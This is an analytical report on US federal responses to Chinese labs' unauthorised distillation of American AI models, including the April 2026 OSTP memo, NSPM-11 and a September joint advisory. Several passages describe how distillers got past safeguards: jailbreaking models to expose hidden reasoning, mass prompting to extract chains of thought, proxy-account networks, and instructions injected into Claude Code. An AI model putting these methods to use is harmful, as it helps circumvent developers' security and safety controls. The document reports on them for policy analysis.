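# Federal measures promised in the April 2026 Kratsios memo against AI distillation campaigns

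## What distillation is and what US labs reported before the memo

Distillation trains one AI model, called the student, on the outputs of another, called the teacher. The student gains some of the teacher's abilities for much less than developing them independently would cost, which is why AI companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. The practice became a question of US policy in February 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic accused Chinese competitors of secretly distilling American models, and Google reported similar attempts without naming anyone. On 23 April, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), made the accusation official in a memo titled "Adversarial Distillation of American AI Models" (NSTM-4) and promised the companies federal help.

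### From probabilities to text

*Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) gave distillation its name. The most accurate systems were very large neural networks, or groups of networks with averaged predictions, and these were too slow and costly to serve to large numbers of users. The three researchers, all at Google, trained the large system first and then trained a small network to imitate it.

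The student in this scheme learns from the probabilities the teacher assigns to every possible label, as well as from its top answer. For a photograph of a BMW, an image classifier may give "garbage truck" a tiny probability that is still many times larger than the one it gives "carrot". Those ratios contain much of what the teacher has learned about which things resemble each other, which the label "BMW" alone does not convey.

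Many of these probabilities are so close to zero that they barely affect training, so Hinton and colleagues enlarged them. The network computes a score z<sub>i</sub> for each label i and converts the scores into probabilities q<sub>i</sub>:

$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

The constant T, called the "temperature", is normally 1, and a higher value flattens the distribution. If three labels have scores of 10, 5 and 0, their probabilities are about 0.993, 0.007 and 0.00005 at T = 1. At T = 5 they are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the unlikely labels have some weight in the student's training. The student trains at the same high temperature and uses T = 1 after training.

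In a test on handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors and a smaller one, trained in the ordinary way, made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large one's softened probabilities, it made 74. The researchers then removed every 3 from the smaller network's training examples. After they corrected its bias against answering "3", it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had learned the digit's shape from the small probabilities that the large network assigned to "3" when classifying other digits.

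An outside customer of a commercial language model usually cannot distil it this way, because the customer receives only text and not the full set of probabilities behind it. The term now also covers training a student on that text. The distiller sends the teacher a large number of prompts, saves the answers, and trains the student to give the same answer to the same prompt. Helen Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, described this as a way to make synthetic training data, which developers want because good data is scarce and the amount of it strongly affects how capable a model becomes. The student learns less from a written answer than from a set of probabilities, because the answer leaves out the alternatives. The distiller can compensate by using more prompts and by choosing them to suit a purpose, such as sending thousands of programming tasks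 to make the student better at programming.

The teacher model can also grade the student model's work. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems and receives a reward for good solutions, so someone or something has to judge the attempts. According to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, almost any model can check a simple sum, but only a very capable one can tell whether a whole program has been translated correctly into another programming language. A developer that lacks such a model can use a competitor's as the judge.

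The most detailed public list of methods is in the Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026), published on 23 February. The Forum is an industry non-profit through which leading US developers exchange safety and security information. Much of the list concerns the chain of thought, the written reasoning that a model produces before its answer. Distillers may ask for this reasoning along with the answer, ask the model to criticise and improve a draft chain of thought, or have it grade some work and explain its grading in full. The Forum also described two other methods. The simpler one is to collect prompts and answers. In the more elaborate one, the distiller trains a separate model, a discriminator, to tell the teacher's responses from the student's, then adjusts the student until the discriminator can no longer distinguish them.

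All these methods have innocent uses, as the Frontier Model Forum acknowledged. A mathematician checking a proof wants to see the working, and a software company testing its own product may well use a stronger model to grade it. It is therefore hard to tell from a single request why someone made it.

### When distillation is adversarial

Google makes its fast, inexpensive Gemini Flash models by distilling larger Gemini models. OpenAI offers distillation tools to business customers, and the Allen Institute for AI used distillation to build Olmo 3, an open-weight model (anyone can download and run its trained parameters). Academics distil commercial models for research, and according to Toner the field largely accepts this as long as the resulting model does not compete with the owner of the original.

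Adversarial distillation is distillation without the permission of the teacher model's owner, usually through concealed access and in violation of the owner's terms of service. The training procedure can be identical to the one a lab uses to distill its own models.

The boundary is less clear than that definition suggests. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models at the Allen Institute, wrote in Interconnects' *The distillation panic* that the terms for the Claude and GPT services generally forbid customers to build competing language models, but that the companies have mostly not enforced this. During the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, a lawyer asked Musk whether his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology. Musk remarked that AI companies generally distil one another, then answered, "Partly." Whether that counts as adversarial depends on the definition. CNAS limits the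 term to work done for a foreign adversary or for entities under its jurisdiction, which excludes xAI, while the Frontier Model Forum applies no test of nationality.

Lambert would rather speak of "jailbreaking" or "abuse" than "distillation attacks", because the objectionable part is how the Chinese labs gained access. Those terms seem to describe the conduct accurately. A rule against fraudulent access would also leave most research alone, including much that a rule against distillation itself would cover.

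"Model theft", another common phrase, is misleading for a different reason. A distiller never obtains the teacher's weights, the numbers that make up the model. Bahrad Sokhansanj (2026) pointed out in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* that the model remains a black box to the distiller. The distiller gets training data, and still needs its own chips and engineers to train a model on it.

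### How barred users reach US models

Business customers typically use a model through an API, which lets their software send requests and receive answers. Anthropic does not sell access to its model, Claude, in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere. A Chinese lab that wants Claude's answers in bulk therefore needs a proxy account, which hides who is using it and can be bought from vendors.

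Part of that market consists of transfer stations, grey-market resellers that relay requests to US models from places where access is barred. Besides AI labs, their customers include professors, students, programmers and hobbyists, according to Lawfare, and some pay 70 to 90 percent less than the official price. This demand keeps the resellers in business and makes distillation harder to detect, because requests for training data are mixed with requests for translation and homework help. A provider that traces an account to a transfer station therefore knows that the user wanted to hide, but not yet whether they were collecting training data.

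Developers usually hide their models' chains of thought from users or show only a summary, partly because the full version is such good training material. Some distillers respond by jailbreaking the model, which means prompting it to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. Others ask the model to reconstruct its reasoning afterward. The reconstruction may differ from the reasoning the model actually used, but a student model can still be trained on it.

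### The disclosures of February 2026

A year earlier, after the Chinese lab DeepSeek, based in Hangzhou, released its R1 model in January 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft had both claimed that DeepSeek trained the model partly on ChatGPT's outputs, according to *OpenAI Alleges China’s DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026) from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute.

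On 12 February 2026 OpenAI sent a memo to the House select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. The company wrote that it had seen "accounts associated with DeepSeek employees" getting around its access restrictions, including through third-party routers that masked where requests came from. DeepSeek staff had also written code to collect outputs from US models automatically, according to passages quoted in a Reuters report in The News. A Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026) added that OpenAI had detected "new, obfuscated methods" of evading its defences. OpenAI conceded that distillation has legitimate uses but objected to "imitation frontier AI models", in a line quoted in The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026).

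Google published its own findings the same day, in Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026). Its main case was a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that tried to make Gemini output its full reasoning instead of the usual summary. Google's analysts took the range of questions as a sign that someone wanted to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Google said its systems recognised the attempt in real time and protected the reasoning.

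Google attributed such attempts to "researchers and private sector companies globally" and named no company or country. Later accounts went further than Google's report. Toner told senators that all three US companies had reported attacks by Chinese firms, and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy made the same claim in *AI Distillation Attacks*.

Anthropic made the most specific allegations on 23 February 2026, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*. It counted over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and attributed them to three Chinese labs.

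| Lab | Exchanges | What the lab sought | Basis of the attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding, tool use and the coordination of tools | Request metadata and infrastructure, with timing that fitted MiniMax's public product plans |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision | Request metadata that matched public profiles of senior staff |
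| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, "censorship-safe" answers to political questions | Request metadata that led to individual researchers |

MiniMax accounts for roughly four fifths of the traffic and DeepSeek, which OpenAI had singled out eleven days earlier, for about one percent. Sokhansanj inferred from the low figure that DeepSeek's use of Claude may have been closer to what other AI companies do. But the figure covers only Claude, and OpenAI's complaint was about DeepSeek's use of OpenAI's models. The content of the requests also matters, because DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against set criteria, as a reward model for reinforcement learning, and write out step by step the reasoning behind finished responses.

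The accounts averaged about 700 exchanges each, so Anthropic detected the campaigns mainly from patterns across accounts. It described synchronised traffic, shared payment methods and prompts that repeated the same structure tens of thousands of times. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. Anthropic detected the MiniMax campaign while it was still under way. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

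All of this evidence comes from the firms that say they were harmed. Anthropic expressed "high confidence" in its attributions and described the kinds of data behind them, but it did not publish the records, so outsiders cannot repeat the analysis. Anthropic also had a policy interest, since it has long supported export controls on advanced chips and argued in the same post that distillation strengthens the case for them. In support of the allegations, OpenAI and Anthropic each named DeepSeek, and Anthropic said that industry partners had in some cases seen the same actors on their own platforms. DeepSeek did not immediately answer Reuters' questions about the OpenAI memo, and none of the three labs had responded publicly to Anthropic when TechInformed covered its report. Toner, who sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023, said there was strong evidence that Chinese companies distil American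 models, but considered it unclear how much they gain. What the companies have published makes her first judgement hard to dispute, though the exact totals come from Anthropic alone.

The companies and their supporters allege two harms, one commercial and one to safety. They say US developers spend billions on training and recover the money through subscriptions and API fees, so a competitor that acquires the same abilities cheaply and gives the resulting model away undercuts them. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* likens the effect to a subsidy for the world market at American developers' expense. The safety concern is that a student learns what its training examples contain, and a distiller who collects programming answers has little reason to collect the teacher's refusals to help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. The Frontier Model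 Forum expects such a student to keep strong coding abilities but to have learned little, if any, of the teacher's safety training. Anthropic likewise called distilled models "unlikely" to retain safeguards. Both statements are predictions, and neither document reports testing a model distilled by one of the accused labs. Sokhansanj has proposed that the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation find out whether distillation transfers or removes safeguards.

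## What the memo committed the government to do

Kratsios signed the memo on 23 April 2026 and addressed it to the heads of executive departments and agencies. OSTP's *Science* page lists it among the National Science and Technology Memoranda (NSTMs). It has less authority than a national security directive signed by the president, such as NSPM-11 of June 2026, although IAPS and CNAS both made it sound like one by expanding NSTM as "National Security and Technology Memorandum".

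### The accusation and its limits

Kratsios wrote that the US government has information about "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" by foreign entities, mainly in China, to distil leading American models. He wrote that these entities used tens of thousands of proxy accounts to escape detection and jailbreaking to expose proprietary information. The White House was now backing a public case that had rested on the companies' own disclosures. But Anthropic had described the same methods in February, and its count of about 24,000 fraudulent accounts is consistent with "tens of thousands". Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether federal agencies found the campaigns independently or relied on what the companies had told them.

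He also conceded that models built this way "do not replicate the full performance of the original", as quoted in Defense One's *China has ‘deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns’ to steal US AI models* (2026). They do let foreign companies release products that seem comparable "on select benchmarks" for a fraction of the cost. Kratsios also warned that, as detection improves, developers who build on such "fragile foundations" should have little confidence in their own models, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*. These statements are consistent with commercial harm, since a customer who chooses by price and benchmark scores may not notice the shortfall. They do not show how much real capability the distillers gain, which Toner had also considered unclear.

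Kratsios wrote that distillers can strip out security protocols and the mechanisms that keep a model "ideologically neutral" and "truth-seeking". The complaint about neutrality reflects the administration's domestic politics. The Decoder's *Trump science advisor says Chinese actors are copying American AI* said the administration wants US developers to build its political messaging into their models in the name of "neutrality".

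Kratsios accepted that legitimate distillation has a place in AI development, including the development of open-weight models. He objected to campaigns that are unauthorised, secret and very large. His promises cover only "industrial-scale" activity by foreign actors, which is narrower than the usual definition of adversarial distillation. They would not apply to xAI if it distilled OpenAI's models, or to a foreign student who collects a few thousand answers for a thesis. It is unclear where the boundary lies between the student's activity and MiniMax's 13 million exchanges, because the summary in Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* gives no threshold. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges could fall on either side.

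Fudan University's *America's “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) called the distinction a double standard. Its examples include Alpaca and Vicuna, which researchers at Stanford and Berkeley trained on text from OpenAI's GPT models, and Composer 2, a coding model that the American company Anysphere built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. The Composer example is weak because Moonshot had released Kimi's weights for others to use. Alpaca and Vicuna are more relevant because their makers did use a competitor's outputs, but the critique does not allege that they used thousands of false accounts to conceal it. Kratsios has maintained the distinction. In July 2026, while the administration was accusing Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable model, he said that legitimate distillation "plays a vital role" in open innovation, according to Axios' *White House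 draws new AI line on China* (2026).

### The four commitments and how to test them

The memo committed the government to share information with US AI companies about foreign attempts at large-scale distillation, including "the tactics employed and actors involved" (quoted in Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*). The companies already know a good deal about tactics because they see the prompts, but they are less able to learn who is behind an account bought from a reseller. CNAS suggested that the National Security Agency (NSA) could identify the affiliations behind anonymous credentials and map the commercial networks that transfer stations use. Much of this information would have to be unclassified, because few AI companies have staff with security clearances or rooms for handling classified material.

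The government has kept this promise if an agency gives companies new, specific information about both actors and tactics that they can use to find or close accounts. A bulletin that repeats Anthropic's February findings would fit the promise's wording but help companies very little. Reports that companies send to the government do not count, because the promise was for the government to inform companies.

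Kratsios also promised to enable the private sector "to better coordinate against such attacks". Defense One presented this as a result of the government sharing information with companies, while Digital Policy Alert listed it as a separate commitment. The second reading makes more sense, because federal intelligence does not remove the obstacles to companies sharing with each other. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun exchanging information about distillation through the Frontier Model Forum by early April, before the memo. According to a Bloomberg report cited by Just Security, they limited what they shared because they were unsure what antitrust rules let competitors tell one another.

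That exchange therefore doesn't show whether the government kept its promise. Keeping it requires federal action that lets companies share more than they did in April, such as written antitrust guidance from the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission. The AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, a threat intelligence hub that the administration proposed in its July 2025 AI Action Plan, would also count if it handled distillation and the companies used it.

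The government will work with industry to develop best practices to "identify, mitigate, and remediate" industrial-scale distillation. Mitigation means limiting what the distiller collects. Remediation is harder to picture, because a company can close the accounts afterwards but cannot take back answers that a student model has already learned from.

CNAS wanted the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, to lead this work. The guidance could cover checks on business customers, limits on request rates and ways to spot abnormal traffic. Smaller developers would probably gain most, since Anthropic and Google already have specialists who look for these campaigns. The government can fairly be said to have kept this commitment if an agency and the companies have produced guidance together and developers outside the largest labs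 can obtain it. Some of the guidance could stay private, because a detailed account of detection methods would also help distillers. The Frontier Model Forum's issue brief does not count, because the industry published it two months before the memo.

Kratsios promised only to "explore a range of measures" to hold foreign actors accountable, which the government could do without adopting any. IAPS complained that he named no mechanism or enforcement plan, and asked the White House to state which legal powers it meant to use. Paul Nakasone, a retired general and former NSA director, told reporters that the options might include export controls, diplomatic protests and tailored technology restrictions.

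Just Security defended the vague wording, arguing that if the aim is to make Chinese labs stop, a president who can delay a penalty, or withdraw it in return for better conduct, has more bargaining power than one legally required to impose it. That is a good argument for discretion, but the threat has to be credible, and the United States has long responded weakly to Chinese theft of intellectual property. The commitment therefore needs two tests. The literal test is whether officials can show which measures they considered. The stricter test is whether the government has imposed a material penalty on a named foreign actor because of distillation, for example by freezing assets or by adding a lab to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign parties to which US exports need a licence. A diplomatic protest, such as the one in the State Department's cable of 24 April, meets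 only the literal test.

### Legal force

The memo is a policy statement, not an executive order or a binding regulation, as The Next Web's *White House accuses China of industrial-scale AI model distillation* explained. It took effect the day Kratsios issued it, but it created no offence or penalty and cannot exempt companies from antitrust law. Agencies that act on it must use their existing powers.

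Digital Policy Alert attributes all four commitments to "the United States Government", and its summary lists no deadline, lead agency, budget or reporting requirement. The previous memo in the series, NSTM-3 on nuclear power in space, did give agencies "concrete responsibilities and deadlines", according to the Washington Examiner's *White House orders NASA and Pentagon to develop nuclear space reactors*. The law firm Pillsbury noted that NSTM-3 assigned roles to NASA and the departments of War and Energy. However, NSTM-3 had firmer backing because it partly implemented an executive order, while Kratsios tied the distillation memo to the AI Action Plan, which is a policy document.

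The memo can also be compared with Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 to strengthen AI security. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists nine tasks in the order, all assigned to specific agencies and eight with due dates. The Treasury, for instance, had 30 days to lead the creation of a clearinghouse for AI-related cyber threats. The order came without new money too, so the memo's lack of a budget is fairly ordinary and matters less than its lack of deadlines and a lead agency.

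None of the four promises has a deadline, and no single official is accountable for them. This matters because the necessary powers are spread across several agencies. Intelligence agencies know about foreign actors, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission interpret antitrust law, and the Commerce and Treasury departments can impose restrictions. OSTP advises the president and cannot do this work itself. By late November 2026, it had not issued a follow-up in the same series, though its list included two newer memos, one on research priorities and one on screening orders for synthetic DNA and RNA.

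Without a reporting duty, the promises are also hard to check from outside. An agency may have good reasons to brief companies in private, so public silence is only weak evidence that nothing happened, though it doesn't suggest that the agency acted either.

### First reactions

Kratsios named no company, although Anthropic had named three in February. Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun nonetheless called the charge groundless and said it smeared the achievements of China's AI industry, O'Brien (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models*.

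The memo came out three weeks before Trump was due to meet Xi Jinping in Beijing on 14 May, with export controls likely to be on the agenda. Its timing drew as much comment as its content, and The Next Web asked whether it would begin a campaign of enforcement or serve as a bargaining position. Either purpose would explain why the memo accuses China in strong language but commits the government to no particular penalty.

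In the Lawfare cybersecurity newsletter *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, Uren (2026) called the promised measures reasonable and expected them to make some difference, but not to stop Chinese labs. They reminded him of the ineffective steps the US had taken during two decades of Chinese intellectual property theft. He was most disappointed that Kratsios had left out export controls on semiconductors, which he considered the government's most effective tool. As an example, he cited DeepSeek's V4 model, whose release was delayed considerably because DeepSeek tried to train it on Huawei's chips, failed, and went back to Nvidia's. Uren suspected that the White House had avoided the subject so as not to upset the summit.

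IAPS made the same criticism, since a distiller still needs advanced chips to train a competitive model and run it for customers. It also pointed to a related gap that lets Chinese companies rent American chips in data centres outside China and use them remotely.

The critics are right that a full response has to include export controls on chips. The administration had been loosening those controls. In January 2026, the Commerce Department replaced its presumption against exporting Nvidia's H200 chips to China with case-by-case review. But tighter controls would not make the memo's measures unnecessary. They limit how much a lab can do with distilled data, but they also make that data more attractive, because a lab short of chips saves computing power when an American model writes its training examples. Uren called export controls and measures against distillation complementary.

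It is also reasonable to start with information and defence. The government can brief companies and help them write guidance without a new law or Beijing's consent, and this work is useful whoever the distiller is. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology at the Brookings Institution, told O'Brien that separating unauthorised distillation from ordinary requests is like "looking for needles in an enormous haystack". He thought coordination among the labs could help and that the federal government could do much to arrange it.

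Penalties also need better evidence than the public had in April. The companies' disclosures showed large-scale distillation, but not how much any one lab depended on it. Just Security argued that knowing this would help the government fit its response to each lab's conduct. Mistaken penalties would also hurt Americans. Cloud companies would have to screen customers for links to a listed lab, and full sanctions would raise hard questions for US firms that have built products on Chinese open-weight models, as Anysphere did.

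Just Security argued that private defences alone cannot change the incentives of Chinese labs, which gain a great deal from distillation and risk very little. It urged the Commerce and Treasury departments to consider penalties they can already impose, without waiting for Congress to pass the Model Theft Act.

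## How federal agencies gave companies intelligence after April 2026

After April 2026, federal agencies gave AI companies information about distillation mainly through a public advisory that accused six Chinese companies by name. President Trump also ordered four officials to form partnerships through which companies could learn more in private. No such partnership was publicly known by early December 2026.

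### The order to form partnerships

Section 4(c) of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), a directive on AI in the military and the intelligence agencies, ordered four officials to develop partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" to help secure the most advanced American AI, "including from malicious distillation attacks". The four were the heads of the War and Energy departments, the NSA's director and the Director of National Intelligence, and they had to consult the president's science adviser, a post that Kratsios holds. The directive gave them 120 days. Trump signed it on 5 June, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, so the deadline was 3 October.

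The April memo set no deadline and named no lead agency. Section 4(c) of NSPM-11 set a deadline and named four officials, but it made no single official accountable for the result. Elsewhere in NSPM-11, Trump told agencies to send a joint strategy on AI risk to the White House for review before publication. Section 4(c) doesn't require anyone to report on the partnerships or publish anything about them, so one could run for years without outsiders hearing of it.

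The NSA's AI Security Center is responsible for the practical work, according to *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide from Horizon, which places technical experts in federal offices. The NSA set up the centre in 2023, inside a larger unit that helps defence contractors and other companies protect their networks. The agency has since renamed it the *Super Intelligence Security Center*, using Trump's preferred term for AI.

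In September 2024 the head of that larger NSA unit told The Washington Times (2024) that her team was forming a few partnerships with leading AI companies. The NSA wanted to share what it knew about foreign governments that targeted AI, so that companies could "disrupt the activity at scale". Section 4(c) therefore extended work that was at least 21 months old, and any partnership that becomes public may predate Kratsios's promise.

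Trump listed six kinds of help that a partnership may include. Sharing threat intelligence is closest to what Kratsios promised. Joint red-team exercises, in which agency and company staff would attack the company's systems to find weaknesses, could show whether outsiders can extract a model's hidden chain of thought. Technical support like that given to defence contractors could help detect distillation, as could joint research that companies cannot do alone. The other two, vetting staff and securing data centres, are aimed at spies and the theft of model weights, and do little against a distiller, who needs only a customer account.

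Because the list is optional, a partnership limited to background checks would satisfy the order even if the company learned nothing about distillation. In section 4(e), Trump also told the Director of National Intelligence to prioritize collecting and analysing intelligence on foreign AI. The State Department must plan how to share those findings with allies, but 4(e) does not mention US companies. Agencies could learn a great deal about Chinese labs under 4(e) without having to share it with US companies, except through the voluntary arrangements in 4(c).

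In NSPM-11, Trump told agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the directive's policies, but he allowed waivers of up to a year for reasons that include threat intelligence sharing. A company could therefore lose its other federal work and still receive threat warnings.

### What came of the order

The 120-day deadline passed on 3 October without an announcement. The NSA invites industry to work with its centre but names no partner companies on the centre's public page. Geller (2026) reported in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that on 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's dealings with AI firms, critical infrastructure organisations and civil society groups. Its leader, Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, holds one of the four offices responsible for the partnerships.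 But the force is not itself a partnership with a company, and nothing in the announcement Geller quoted concerns distillation.

Public silence is especially weak evidence here, because the NSA and the leading labs have kept other dealings secret. On 6 December, VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that, in private conversations since the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA and CAISI they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption, and that the administration had asked them to pause that work. VandeHei also reported that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration had rejected or pulled back several. As recently as August, Defense One (2026) had found it unclear whether companies were providing any models under the government's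 voluntary pre-release programme.

The three companies in VandeHei's account are the same three that reported distillation in February. They evidently have a confidential channel to the NSA, and some intelligence officials feared that China could steal the encryption work, so Chinese copying was a related concern. But VandeHei described companies giving information to the government, whereas Kratsios promised that the government would give information to companies. No public account describes an agency privately telling a lab which Chinese company was behind a group of accounts.

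### The Commerce Department's separate channel

Trump did not mention the Commerce Department in NSPM-11. Horizon noted that some observers found the department's small role in the June directives surprising, because its AI centre, CAISI, already had voluntary agreements with the leading developers. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced those with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, along with the renegotiation of earlier agreements.

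Under these agreements CAISI evaluates models before their release and does "targeted research" on their capabilities and on AI security. Developers give CAISI access to their models, whereas intelligence about distillers would have to pass from CAISI to the developers. CAISI is part of a standards agency and does not collect intelligence itself, so it would first have to get this information from the NSA or another intelligence agency. Horizon reported that CAISI and the NSA's centre cooperate on evaluations.

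CAISI has contributed by testing Chinese models and publishing the results. In an evaluation that NIST (2025) released in September 2025, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8 percent for the US models. These figures can help people choose a model. They are consistent with the prediction that distilled models lose safeguards, but they cannot show that distillation was the cause, because DeepSeek may have put less effort into safety training. Testing a finished model also cannot help Anthropic or OpenAI find the accounts that supplied its training data.

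The centre has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). According to *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story of 8 November carried by PBS News, its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the centre's independence. Those concerns could affect what companies are willing to tell the centre, since developers give it access to unreleased models voluntarily.

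### The September advisory

On 8 September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The advisory cites both the April memo and NSPM-11, as SecureWorld noted in *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026). It is the clearest attempt to deliver what Kratsios promised among everything agencies have made public.

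The agencies accused six companies of extracting "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges/requests" from US models since at least late 2024. Language models process text in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

| Company and the models it trained | Period | US models the agencies list | Abilities the company sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek (R1, V3) | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | Twelve, from the Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok families | Reasoning, legal work, writing, answering questions, agentic functions |
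| Moonshot AI (Kimi K2, Kimi K3) | Since mid-2025 | Eighteen, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-4o | Software engineering, mathematics, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | Late 2025 | Claude 4, Claude Opus, Claude Sonnet, GPT-5 | Software engineering, customer service, creating images and characters |
| MiniMax (M2) | Late 2025 | Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus, three Gemini models | Chain-of-thought reasoning, software engineering |
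| StepFun (Step 4) | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Nine Claude and GPT models | Coding, agentic functions |
| Z.AI | By mid-2026 | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 | Chain-of-thought reasoning |

"Agentic functions" let a model carry out a task in many steps, usually with software tools. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has these functions. The agencies wrote that MiniMax used it to develop its own software and also inserted instructions meant to trick it into operating as if it were a MiniMax product.

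The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reported that none of the six companies answered its requests for comment and that a Chinese embassy spokesman rejected the allegations.

### How much evidence the agencies showed

The agencies made specific accusations but gave little of the evidence behind them. Their entries on DeepSeek and Moonshot cite only DeepSeek's own technical report and do not explain how the agencies connected particular requests to either company. Anthropic also withheld its records in February, but it described the basis of each attribution.

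Some of the material repeats what Anthropic had already published. According to SecureWorld, this includes MiniMax's rapid switch to a new Claude model, DeepSeek's requests for step-by-step reasoning and the large networks of fraudulent accounts. The headline volume also adds less than it seems to, because Anthropic alone had counted 16 million exchanges, which would total eight billion tokens at an average of 500 tokens each.

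Other details are harder to trace to one company's disclosures. Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI were not among the labs Anthropic named in February, although Anthropic had since accused Alibaba. The agencies described how StepFun pooled employee accounts and spread sessions evenly among them. They also described central systems that chose a route for each request by price and availability, removed identifying metadata and switched routes when a provider blocked one. Anthropic can see the requests that reach Claude, but not those the same system sends to Gemini. The description therefore probably required either records from several providers or intelligence from the Chinese side. The agencies did not say which, so it is unclear how much federal collection contributed.

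The advisory's boldest conclusion is that distillation is the "critical core" of these companies' model development, not a supplement to it. The agencies inferred this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. But the number of requests measures how much material a lab collected, and is weak evidence of how much that material contributed to its model's ability. A lab might collect billions of tokens and discard most of them, or use them to refine a model that already worked. Just Security noted that the gain from a given campaign is hard to measure from outside. To support their conclusion, the agencies would need evidence from inside the labs, such as the composition of a training dataset or the results of training with and without the distilled data. They may have such evidence, but they did not publish it.

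The agencies were more careful about Beijing's role, writing that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". US intelligence analysts conventionally use "likely" for a probability of roughly 55 to 80 percent, so if the agencies followed that convention, they left considerable room for doubt. They also alleged only that the government knew what the companies were doing, which The Next Web stressed is different from directing them. SecureWorld found no direct evidence of state direction or coordination in the advisory.

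News coverage did not always make that distinction. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* described the practice as "tacitly encouraged but not directed" by leaders in Beijing. Encouragement is a stronger charge than awareness. A government that regulates its AI companies closely could easily know what they were doing without approving of it, and Chinese officials could have learned about the campaigns from Anthropic's public report in February.

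### Dates and licences that do not fit

The advisory's timeline conflicts with the release dates of some of the models concerned. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek distilled the twelve US models "between late 2024 and mid-2025". OpenAI released GPT-5 and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 in early August 2025, which could loosely count as mid-2025, but Anthropic did not release Claude Sonnet 4.5 until the end of September.

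A larger problem is that nine of the twelve US models that the agencies say DeepSeek used to train V3 and R1 came out too late to contribute to the original versions. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. The nine include every Claude, Gemini and Grok model on the list. Of the other three, GPT-4 and GPT-4o were available in time, and the one listed as "GPT-4 Mini" may have been. OpenAI never sold a model under that exact name, and the agencies may have meant GPT-4o mini, from 2024, or GPT-4.1 mini, from April 2025.

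The US models could have contributed to later versions. DeepSeek issued a revised R1 in May 2025 and revised V3 several times, with the V3.2 versions appearing between late September and December. If the agencies meant the whole V3 series, their list of US models is possible, but their end date is wrong and should be late 2025. The entry on MiniMax supports this reading because it includes Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released in November 2025, a few weeks after MiniMax released M2 but before it released an updated M2 in December. The agencies seem to have used a model's name for both the original and its successors.

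StepFun's entry does not have such problems, since all nine models in it were on the market by December 2025, which fits the period the agencies gave.

These errors do not clear DeepSeek, because OpenAI and Anthropic each relied on their own records to report distillation by DeepSeek, not on a later government document with a wrong end date. But the errors do weaken the agencies' criticism of DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost, which they called misleading because it leaves out the cost of data obtained by distillation. The figure comes from the technical report on the original V3 and covers that model's final training run. That run ended before Claude 3.7 or GPT-5 existed, so it cannot have used data from either. The criticism could still hold for data from GPT-4 or GPT-4o, but the agencies did not estimate how much data DeepSeek took from those models or what it would have cost.

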